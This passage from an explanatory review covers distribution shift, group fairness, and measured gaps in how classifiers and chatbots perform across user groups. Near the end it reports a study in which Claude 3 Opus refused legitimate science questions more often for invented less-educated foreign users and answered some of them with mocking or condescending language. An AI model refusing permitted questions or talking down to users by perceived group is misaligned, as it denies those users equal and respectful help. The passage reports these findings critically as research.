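A language model can face the same problem as the clinic's program. If someone asks "When is Mother's Day?", the right answer in the United States is the second Sunday in May, while in Britain it is a Sunday in Lent, usually in March. If 90 percent of the people who ask are American, a chatbot that always gives the date in May is right for 90 percent of them. If half are British, it is right for only half, although the prompts are identical. The model may well have learned both dates in pretraining, but the prompt doesn't determine which one to give.

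If most of the people who write or compare example answers are American, post-training on their pooled judgments makes the model more likely to give the date in May, just as the clinic's program learned a probability close to group A's.

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot can give both dates or ask where the user lives. It may also have more context, such as British spelling, earlier messages or a location in the user's account. This context is part of $x$, so the more of it there is, the less often people from different groups send the same input. The problem then becomes more like the bird photographs example, where the input determines the answer.

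Liu and colleagues conjecture that strong changes in $P(y|x)$ are less likely in vision and language tasks, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed, and because people create the labels by looking at the input. This is plausible for bird photographs, where the person writing the label works from the same image as the model. It is less convincing for chatbots, because users judge an answer knowing their own country, age, job and health, and a prompt may mention none of these. Liu and colleagues' experiments use tabular data, so they cannot show how often such missing facts change the best answer.

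### Which shifts occur in real data

Missing information seems to be a common problem in tabular data. Liu and colleagues tested 22 training methods on five datasets about income, moving house, health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another.

To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method that compares the two populations on a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to

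$$\frac{P(x)\,P'(x)}{P(x) + P'(x)}$$

This distribution concentrates on inputs that are common in both populations. If the model makes more errors on these shared inputs in the new population, the extra errors come from a change in $P(y|x)$. The rest of the performance drop comes from inputs that became more or less common.

The researchers looked at 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2 percent of these pairs, more than half of the loss came from changes in $P(y|x)$, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80 percent. Because the researchers chose pairs with large losses, the result shows which shifts reduce accuracy most in these datasets, but not how common each kind is overall.

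One of the models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues trained it on Californians and tested it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 10.3 points lower. They attributed 89 percent of the loss to a change in $P(y|x)$ and suspected that language was part of the reason, since Spanish is the main language there. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. The same addition brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so the missing variable can differ between new populations.

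They also tested a deliberate group shift. They split Californians at about age 25, took 80 percent of the training data from the younger group, and reversed the proportions for testing. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, slightly more than in the move to Puerto Rico. Age was one of the model's inputs, so no input could come from both groups and the invariance condition held. This was therefore a pure covariate shift, and none of the loss came from a change in $P(y|x)$.

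The two shifts affect model selection differently. In the age experiment, models that were more accurate on the old age mix were usually more accurate on the new one too, with $R^2 = 0.841$ for a linear fit. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, $R^2$ was only 0.191, so developers could infer little about a model's accuracy in Puerto Rico from its accuracy in California.

There is also evidence that $P(y|x)$ is often similar across demographic groups. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group in each of several popular datasets (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest (such as non-white women). The model made only slightly more errors than the best model of the same type for the smaller group. But this test counts only right and wrong answers, so it can miss differences in probability. If 80 percent of people with the same input have a condition in one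 group and 60 percent in another, "yes" is the best answer for both.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the same study, reports similar results for eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Changes in $P(y|x)$ were still the most common, and methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. One alternative is to give the model the missing context. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to encode each row of a table along with information about the place the row comes from, and tests this approach on 7,650 natural shifts between places.

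There is less evidence on how often each shift occurs in image data. *A Fine-Grained Analysis* and its 2025 successor create their shifts by choosing which images to put in the training set, so their results show how models perform under a given shift but not how common that shift is in practice.

### Why fairness may not transfer to a new population

Companies and regulators may care more about the gap between groups than about average performance, and a new mix of groups affects the two differently. Chen and colleagues study two common measures of this gap. Demographic parity requires a model to give the same share of positive predictions, such as loan approvals, in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group.

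Both measures ignore the groups' sizes. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, such a gap cannot change unless the distribution of inputs and labels changes within at least one group. A pure group shift can therefore raise the average error a lot, but it cannot make a model that was fair by either measure unfair by that measure.

They then work out how much the gap can grow under particular kinds of change. Suppose that the share of qualified applicants in group $g$ goes from $Q_g$ to $Q'_g$, but qualified applicants look the same as before, and so do unqualified ones. This is a label shift within the group. The model's true positive rate $\beta_g^+$ and false positive rate $\beta_g^-$ stay the same, so equalized odds is safe. For two groups, the gap in approval rates can grow by at most

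$$\sum_g |Q'_g - Q_g|\;|\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-|$$

For example, suppose a bank's model approves 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones, a difference of 60 points. If the qualified share of one group rises by ten percentage points, that group's approval rate rises by 0.10 × 60 = 6 points, and the gap between its approval rate and another group's can grow by as much. If the model approved people at random, the group's approval rate would stay the same. The better a model distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants, the more a group's approval rate depends on its qualified share.

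Chen and colleagues checked their bounds against 1,599,229 census records from all fifty US states between 2014 and 2018. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with women and men as the groups, and tested them in other states or four years later. For models tested four years later, the bounds on the change in demographic parity were higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. For models tested in other states, these bounds were useful only at some approval thresholds. Chen and colleagues treated the differences between states as covariate shift, which they acknowledge is only approximately true.

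Schrouff and colleagues found much larger changes in medical data. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using 12,024 cases from a service with 17 sites in two US states. They counted the model as correct if the true condition was among its top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

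The Colombian patients were older (median age 44 versus 40), but by Chen and colleagues' result, a different mix of the same age groups could not have caused the gap. Schrouff and colleagues therefore also compared patients of the same age and sex, and found that three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed, even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For example, in one group of older women with the same diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia. So group shift, label shift and a change in the inputs all occurred together.

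Their other model predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on data from a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from the hospital's cardiac units. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units, even though the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places.

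Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize the odds across age groups in the general units, which shrank the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment left a gap of 11.4 points, larger than before the adjustment. The model's inputs did not include the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all the other variables. As with the patient messages, the distribution of the missing information differed between the two populations.

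## Why a trained model makes more errors on some groups

In Schrouff and colleagues' hospital data, an adjustment that almost closed the gap between age groups in some units left a larger one in others. Choosing a remedy that lasts requires knowing why the group risks $R_g$ differ in the first place. There are four common causes, and they respond differently to the two most popular remedies:

| Cause | Typical sign | More data in the same mix | More weight on the group |
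|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Predictions for the group vary a lot from one training sample to another | Helps | Helps little, because it adds no information |
| Less informative inputs or noisier labels | The group's error levels off at a higher value | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| An objective that favors large groups | Improving one group makes another worse | Doesn't help | Helps this group at another's expense |
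| A spurious correlation | Changing only a misleading cue changes the output | Unreliable | Often helps, if the training data contain exceptions |

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction for each input and group. Bias is the error of the models' typical prediction, measured against that best one. Variance is how much the individual models scatter around their typical prediction. For squared loss, the average risk over all these training samples is

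$$\bar{R}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

so the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. For the 0-or-1 loss, the formula needs some changes of sign, because a model that deviates from a wrong typical prediction may be right.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining on random resamples of their data. Noise is much harder to estimate because few people in a dataset have exactly the same inputs. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when developers compare two models on the same group. They can therefore check whether a more flexible model has less bias without knowing the noise level.

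### Too few examples

Chen, Johansson and Sontag also fitted a curve to each group's error as the number of its training examples $n_g$ grew:

$$R_g(n_g) = \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that remains with unlimited data. If two groups have the same $\delta_g$, enough data will close the gap.

They applied this to 32,561 census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It missed 44.8 percent of the high-earning women and 38.8 percent of the high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples reduced this gap by 40 percent, but the fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The projected gap in false positives was about 8 points, roughly what they had already measured. In another task, predicting book ratings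 from review text, they estimated that more reviews of authors from the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

A model doesn't always make more errors on a smaller group. The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent of the data, even though white patients made up 70.8 percent. Training a separate model for a small group doesn't necessarily help it. In preliminary tests, separate models for each group made more errors on both groups than a shared model, because neither could learn from the other group's examples.

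### Less informative inputs and noisier labels

In the clinic example from the previous section, even a program that received each sender's group would be wrong for 20 percent of senders in group A and 30 percent in group B. More messages of the same kind wouldn't change this, but a blood test might. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise differs between groups, the only ways to equalize the groups' errors are to obtain more information or accept predictions that are worse than the best possible ones.

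Noise seems to explain part of the gap in the income data. One estimate put the lowest achievable error at 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women. To find out where information was missing, the researchers compared errors within occupations. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women but only 15.7 percent of high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other occupations. They suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' salaries less well for women. If so, finer job categories could help.

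Measurement noise can harm groups unequally even when all of them have the same amount of it. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains this for linear models. When an input is noisy, the best linear rule pulls every prediction toward the population average, which is close to the average of the largest group. Suppose 90 percent of people belong to a group with an average skill of 50 and 10 percent to a group with an average of 60, so the population average is 51. If noisy test scores lead the rule to shrink every difference from 51 by a fifth, the average prediction is 50.2 for the large group, which is 0.2 too high, and 58.2 for the small group, which is 1.8 too low. A more accurate test would reduce both errors, but testing more people would not, because it would only estimate the same rule more precisely.

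Mistakes in the labels can have a similar effect. If annotators randomly mislabel 10 percent of a group's test examples in a yes-or-no task, even a perfect model will have a measured error of 10 percent. Random mistakes in the training labels tend to average out as data accumulate, but systematic ones don't. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to miss it too.

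### When one prediction has to serve two groups

As in Hashimoto and colleagues' toy example, suppose a model must give everyone the same number $\theta$. This time, the true value is 0 for 90 percent of people and 1 for the other 10 percent. With squared loss, the average risk is

$$0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(1-\theta)^2$$

Its derivative is $2\theta - 0.2$, so the minimum is at $\theta = 0.1$. The large group's risk is then 0.01, the small group's is 0.81, and the average is 0.09.

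Minimizing the worst group's risk instead gives $\theta = 0.5$, since moving in either direction would raise one group's loss. Both groups now have a risk of 0.25, so the population average is also 0.25. This change reduces the small group's risk by more than two thirds but almost triples the average risk.

The future mix of groups determines which prediction is better on average. If the small group's share in use is $p$, the first prediction has an average risk of $0.01 + 0.8p$, while the second, cautious one always has 0.25. The two are equal at $p = 0.3$, so the cautious prediction is better on average only if the small group's share more than triples.

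Ten times as much data with the same mix of groups would not change either solution. Giving the small group a total weight of $w$ in training moves the prediction to $\theta = w$, which is only a different compromise. The conflict disappears if the model gets an input that reveals the group and is flexible enough to use it, because it can then predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

Minimizing the worst risk can also harm a group that developers haven't listed. Suppose that 5 percent of people have a true value of −1 but nobody has recorded them as a group, and the group at 0 shrinks to 85 percent. Ordinary training then gives $\theta = 0.05$ and a risk of about 1.10 for the unlisted people. Minimizing the worst risk over the two listed groups still gives $\theta = 0.5$, which raises the unlisted people's risk to 2.25. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version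 in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. In any set of two or more groups, there is at least one for which the following holds if developers omit it: unless ordinary training already minimizes the worst risk among the remaining groups, some solution that does minimize it is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. They stress that this doesn't mean every omitted group suffers.

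### Misleading cues

Errors from a spurious correlation, such as the one between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, are mostly bias rather than noise or variance, because networks trained on different samples of the same data tend to learn the same shortcut.

The models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), like the CelebA network, often classified every minority-group training example correctly but failed on new ones. The drop in accuracy was largest when the misleading feature was simple, such as background brightness or the visibility of a watermark.

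*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that a network classifies most examples by a shortcut and has to fit each exception individually, which makes its predictions on the exceptions fragile. When Kumar slightly altered the inputs of fully trained models, predictions on the exceptions changed far more often than predictions on other examples. Using the examples identified this way to rebalance the Waterbirds training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when using the true group labels. The gain required no new photographs, so a shortage of examples cannot have been the only problem.

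Language models can learn shortcuts for choosing actions, such as which tool to use, as well as for choosing answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which typically call for a search, and 500 math problems, which typically call for Python. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index entry, to all the factual questions. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. After training, they gave the model the same math problems with and without the cue.

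With the web-index tag, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 0.9 percent without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6 percent with the tag and 2.7 percent without it. Accuracy on the grade-school problems was almost the same (83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it), so counting only wrong answers would have missed most of this effect.

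In the reverse experiment, by contrast, attaching code-like cues to the math problems in training did not noticeably increase the use of Python on factual questions from the same source as the training questions. The researchers think this is because the model had learned the factual task but not the math task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45 and 50 percent. When they swapped the cues, search-like tags on math problems still had no clear effect, and code-like tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A strong shortcut formed only when the model had learned to use the tool well and the cue resembled the tool's purpose.

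The correlation also had to be strong. For another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, searches on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue appeared only with factual questions. They rose by 11.7 points when 80 percent of the cues appeared with factual questions, and did not rise at 70 percent. These results come from one model with a single run per condition, so the threshold could easily be different elsewhere. The evidence linking competence to shortcuts comes from only two tasks.

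### Four ways in which training data can be unbalanced

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues classify group shifts by what is skewed in the training data. They divide each input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}|y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a|y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a|x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

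They assume that the first factor stays the same. The second is the influence of the attribute, and the third is the frequency of the label. We can see the attribute's influence in Waterbirds by ignoring the bird and looking only at the background. Water appears in 95 percent of the waterbird pictures but in 26 percent of all training pictures, so seeing water multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7, from 23 to 85 percent.

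The four types are:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall, but only in training.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training, which lowers the model's confidence on inputs that have them.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training, so the model predicts them too seldom.
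- **Attribute generalization:** some values of an attribute are missing from training, so the model has to rely on core features that also work for the new values.

A dataset can have several of these types at once, and Waterbirds has the first three. Researchers can also disagree about which types a dataset has. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, only under attribute imbalance, while Gourabathina and colleagues describe its link between negation words and contradictions as a spurious correlation. None of the four types covers noise. One group's inputs could carry less information even if the dataset had equal numbers of every label and attribute.

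### When rebalancing helps

If a shortage of examples were the main cause, giving a group a larger share of the training data should reliably help it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, using chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and colored handwritten digits. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned its last layer on 11 mixes of equal size, with a group's share ranging from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points.

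The effect on a group's accuracy varied widely across the real datasets, with the slope of the fitted line ranging from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from zero to 100 percent. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, but the skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without them. Three popular explanations did not predict these differences: whether the group was rare in the original training data, whether the model initially did badly on it, and whether its labels were unbalanced.

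Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how differently the model represents the groups. The layers before the last one turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. If two groups with the same label have almost the same distribution of representations, the last layer cannot treat them very differently, whichever group it was trained on. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions for each label. For two models fine-tuned on different mixes, Alloula and colleagues prove that

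$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where $\text{Acc}_g$ is accuracy on group $g$ and $\text{Acc}$ is overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by one point, accuracy on either group can differ by at most five points. This guarantee works in only one direction, since a large $\varepsilon$ allows a large effect but doesn't imply one.

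In the experiments, though, greater separation usually came with greater sensitivity. The digit model, which had to tell odd from even, separated digits below five from higher ones about twice as much as it separated red digits from green. Its accuracy on either range of digits fell sharply when that range became rare in fine-tuning, while the mix of colors hardly affected accuracy. Retraining all layers produced the same pattern, with effects up to ten times as large.

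They then tried the idea on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect, as expected from the separation. These tests covered only yes-or-no tasks with two groups at a time. They also kept the total amount of data fixed, so they don't show the effect of collecting more examples from a group.

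### Predicting one group's performance from another's

Developers could choose between models without measuring each group if a better average always came with better results for every group. By 2023, the evidence that this holds for classifiers was mixed. Earlier research had found that accuracy on new distributions rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old one. For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, typically with 90 percent of the examples from a majority group, and compared each model's accuracy on the majority and minority groups.

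In datasets without a spurious correlation, models that were more accurate on the majority tended to be more accurate on the minority too, and the relationship became linear after a standard transformation of the axes. In datasets with a spurious correlation, the relationship remained curved, and over part of the range, higher accuracy on the majority went with lower accuracy on the minority. To test whether the correlation caused the curve, Liang and colleagues strengthened the correlation while keeping the group sizes fixed, and the curve bent more.

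They also tested a way to predict accuracy without labels, based on how often pairs of models agree. It worked well without spurious correlations but overestimated accuracy when they were present, because models that rely on the same shortcut also agree on wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared prediction methods and found that the methods still failed on groups with a strong spurious correlation. On groups without one, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.64 to 0.79 across five methods, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Missing information can also break the link, as in the shift from California to Puerto Rico that Liu and colleagues studied.

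For language models, most of the closest evidence is about tasks, not groups. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a lower average loss in pretraining doesn't reliably improve performance on a given task, and that on some tasks larger models do no better or even worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a network that improves predictions by using more detailed data. It predicts future accuracy on 66 tasks from past accuracy and the losses on individual tokens, with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. A group's own past results may likewise predict its performance better than the overall average does, but this experiment did not test groups of users.

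### Whether scale closes the gaps

Whether a gap narrows can depend on how researchers measure it. If one group's error rate falls from 10 to 4 percent and another's falls from 20 to 10 percent, the difference between them shrinks from ten percentage points to six, but the ratio grows from 2 to 2.5.

Some evidence suggests that scale and broad pretraining help. More data narrowed the gap in missed high earners in the census experiment, and the X-ray model did well on older patients even though its fine-tuning data included none. But both results come from classifiers, and the second shows only that a group's share of the fine-tuning data can be unimportant, since the earlier training data did include older patients.

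Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models of different sizes to track how gaps between test sets change with scale. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found wider gaps between some varieties of English in larger models trained on the same amount of data. The review argues that a lack of data may therefore not be the main cause of uneven progress.

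*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) found that the benefits of larger multilingual models were inconsistent across languages. Performance correlated more strongly with how well resourced a language is generally than with how much of it was in the model's training data. Gaps also remain within English, the language with the most training text. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in less represented dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20 percent.

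## Measured gaps between groups of users of generative models

Pan and colleagues changed only the wording of the questions in their dialect experiment. A language model has no information about its users beyond its input, so two groups who want the same thing can get systematically different answers only if their inputs differ.

### How a model receives signs of a group

The most obvious sign of a user's group is the language of the prompt. Within one language, dialect, spelling and style can indicate where people grew up or how long they went to school, and spoken input also includes the speaker's accent. Apart from the question itself, users may mention that they are 16 or work as a nurse, and a first name often suggests a gender and sometimes an ethnicity or religion.

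Signs can also come from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes how ChatGPT can store a user's name, whether stated or implied, and use it in later chats. A question about taxes may then reach the model along with a name the user mentioned months earlier.

A gap can arise because the model handles one dialect less well, in which case only the wording matters, not who the user is. It can also arise when the model handles both wordings equally well but adapts its answer to the kind of person the wording suggests. Correcting a prompt's spelling could remove the first kind of gap, but it wouldn't help if the model is responding to the user's stored name.

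The OpenAI researchers call equal treatment of users "first-person fairness". They distinguish it from fairness toward people whom others evaluate with a model, such as job applicants, and suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. An image generator can easily have one kind of fairness without the other, since the people in a picture often belong to different groups from the user who asked for it.

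### Two ways to compare groups

In a counterfactual prompt test, researchers ask a model the same question several times and vary only the signs of who is asking. Alternatively, they can collect real prompts from members of different groups and compare how well the model answered each group's prompts.

To see how these designs differ, write $t$ for a task, meaning what a user wants to know or get done. Let $P_g(t)$ be the share of group $g$'s prompts that concern task $t$, and $L_g(t)$ the model's expected loss on that task when members of the group word it in their own way. The group risk is then $R_g = \sum_t P_g(t)\,L_g(t)$, and the performance gap between groups $A$ and $B$ splits into two parts:

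$$R_A - R_B = \sum_t P_A(t)\,\big(L_A(t) - L_B(t)\big) + \sum_t \big(P_A(t) - P_B(t)\big)\,L_B(t)$$

The first sum is the effect of how the groups ask, and the second is the effect of what they ask about. A counterfactual test measures only the first. Suppose a chatbot makes errors on 5 percent of homework questions and 30 percent of tax questions, no matter who asks. If group A's questions are split evenly between the two topics, while group B's are 90 percent homework and 10 percent tax, the error rate is 17.5 percent for group A and 7.5 percent for group B. A counterfactual test would correctly show that signs of group membership don't affect the error rate, but it would miss this gap of ten percentage points.

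A comparison of real prompts includes both sums, so it is closer to what users experience, but it can't easily separate them. It also requires knowing each user's group and judging answers to questions that have no answer key. Researchers can combine the two designs by resending a real first message under a different name. *First-Person Fairness* notes that this doesn't work for a whole chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

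Chance can affect the results of both designs, because chatbots usually pick tokens at random and so can give different answers to identical prompts. A difference between groups counts as evidence only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same prompt.

The validity of a counterfactual test also depends on whether its invented users resemble real ones. Researchers often have a language model write these users' prompts, but the model may imitate them poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had four models predict how individual people answered two large surveys. On the U.S. General Social Survey, no model did better than a lookup of how people with the same demographics usually answer, which was right 58.9 percent of the time. On the World Values Survey, the models were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the lookup. The paper tested survey answers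 rather than writing style, but its results suggest that a model's imitation of a group can differ a lot from the group's real members.

### Wrong answers and refusals for invented users

Studies of users often merge wrong answers, refusals, and differences in advice on questions with no single right answer. For example, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50 percent for Russian and Chinese in a test of ten chatbots in seven languages. These rates count both false claims and non-responses, although a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a false answer may not.

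The best-known test with invented users also combines the first two outcomes in its accuracy figures, but it reports refusals separately too. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They put a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question. Companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones.

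One biography describes Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a doctorate from Harvard. Another describes Alexei, who is from a small village in Russia, has little schooling and writes in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they were with no biography. On SciQ, GPT-4's drops in accuracy for these users were not statistically significant.

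Alexei differs from Dr. Williams in schooling, country, language and hobbies, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
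| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 percentage points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but only 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Neither being less educated nor being Iranian had a large effect on its own. GPT-4 was almost equally accurate for everyone.

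Llama's results are harder to interpret. Every biography lowered its accuracy by more than 11 points, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Perhaps any irrelevant text before a question lowers a small model's accuracy. Comparing accuracy with and without a biography can't separate this from the effect of the biography's content, so comparing two similar biographies is more informative.

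Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent of questions asked without a biography. It refused 3.0 percent from less educated Americans and 3.8 percent from highly educated foreigners. The other two models refused less educated foreigners no more often than they refused questions without a biography. In one case, Claude declined to tell a less educated Russian user which kind of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but correctly answered "nuclear bombs" when the question had no biography. Refusals count as failures to answer correctly, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy.

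Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. Some responses imitated broken English. The researchers suspect that preference training contributed, because human raters may reward answers that match what they already believe.

They also acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. When they adapted biographies of real doctoral students, the gaps were much smaller. Claude answered 92.9 percent of the SciQ questions correctly for an Iranian man with such a biography and 91.3 percent for an Iranian woman. GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no differences between countries here. The experiment shows that a stated identity can greatly affect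 how a model responds, but not how much accuracy real users with little schooling lose, or whether current models still behave this way.

### The same request in a different style

Most users reveal their group through how they write rather than by stating it. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, propose two measures for this. They treat a prompt $X$ as one of many ways in which a member of group $g$ might word task $t$, and write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer. The first measure, subgroup sensitivity, is the conditional entropy

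$$H(\hat{Y} \mid X, t, g)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, about 0.47 bits if it gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. Zhong and colleagues intend the measure to capture how much answers vary across a group's ways of wording a task. But as written, the formula holds each prompt fixed, so a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would have a sensitivity of zero, even if its answer changed whenever the wording did.

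The second measure, cross-group consistency, is a distance $d$ between the distributions of answers that two groups receive:

$$D_{g,g'}(t) = d\big(P(\hat{Y}\mid t,g),\; P(\hat{Y}\mid t,g')\big)$$

A higher value means less consistency, despite the measure's name. If a model answers "yes" to 70 percent of one group's wordings and 50 percent of another's, the total variation distance is 0.2. The measure requires no answer key, so it can be used for open-ended requests, but it doesn't show which group got the better answers.

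In the main experiment, the language model Llama-2-13B rewrote questions about whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year so that they read as if a white woman, white man, Black woman or Black man were asking about somebody else. A second small model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered them. Its accuracy was 70 percent for both white groups, 75 percent for Black men and 60 percent for Black women. Its sensitivity was 0.28 for Black women and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other groups.

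Zhong and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require retraining. In majority voting, the system rewrites a prompt several times, answers every version and keeps the most common answer. On the income questions, this reduced the largest distance between groups from 0.16 to about 0.09. Prompt neutralization removes signs of the user's group before the model answers. On open-ended prompts, which had no right answer, the largest distance fell from 0.28 to 0.22.

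The invented prompts limit what these numbers can show. In a printed example, the version attributed to a Black woman begins "Hey girl" and includes the word "edumacation", followed by several sentences in which Llama apologizes and refuses to write stereotypes. If all of this went to the second model, as the example suggests, the stray refusal could have caused its wrong answer. For the open-ended prompts, the researchers also changed the rewriting instruction to ask for the style of "another person" instead of naming a group. This removes the imitated style from the prompts as they are written, which no company can do for real users. A distance of zero also doesn't guarantee quality, since a model could achieve it by giving everyone the same wrong answer.

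Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, collected real users' Chinese prompts from chat logs for writing tasks such as summaries, letters and fiction. They had a model translate each prompt into English at different levels of fluency, which ran from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They then gave 5,000 of the English prompts to 34 open-weight models, and a model judge rated the answers from 1 to 5.

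The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes from prompts into their answers, but prompts with poorer content, organization or vocabulary tended to get answers that were weaker in the same respects. One extra level on a dimension of fluency was associated with answers rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

Some of this gap may not be unfair treatment, because a prompt with a low content score is less developed and may contain fewer details, which would make it harder for anyone to answer well. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meaning, better vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators (rank correlation 0.55). The evidence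 for some loss of quality is fairly good because it spans so many models, but the size of the loss for real learners of English remains uncertain.

Such tests also suit medical messages, since a patient's spelling or tone rarely affects which treatment is right. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies the design to both human and model decisions. Gourabathina, Gerych, Pan and Ghassemi study how non-clinical information shapes language models' clinical decisions in *The Medium is the Message*.

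### The same question in another language

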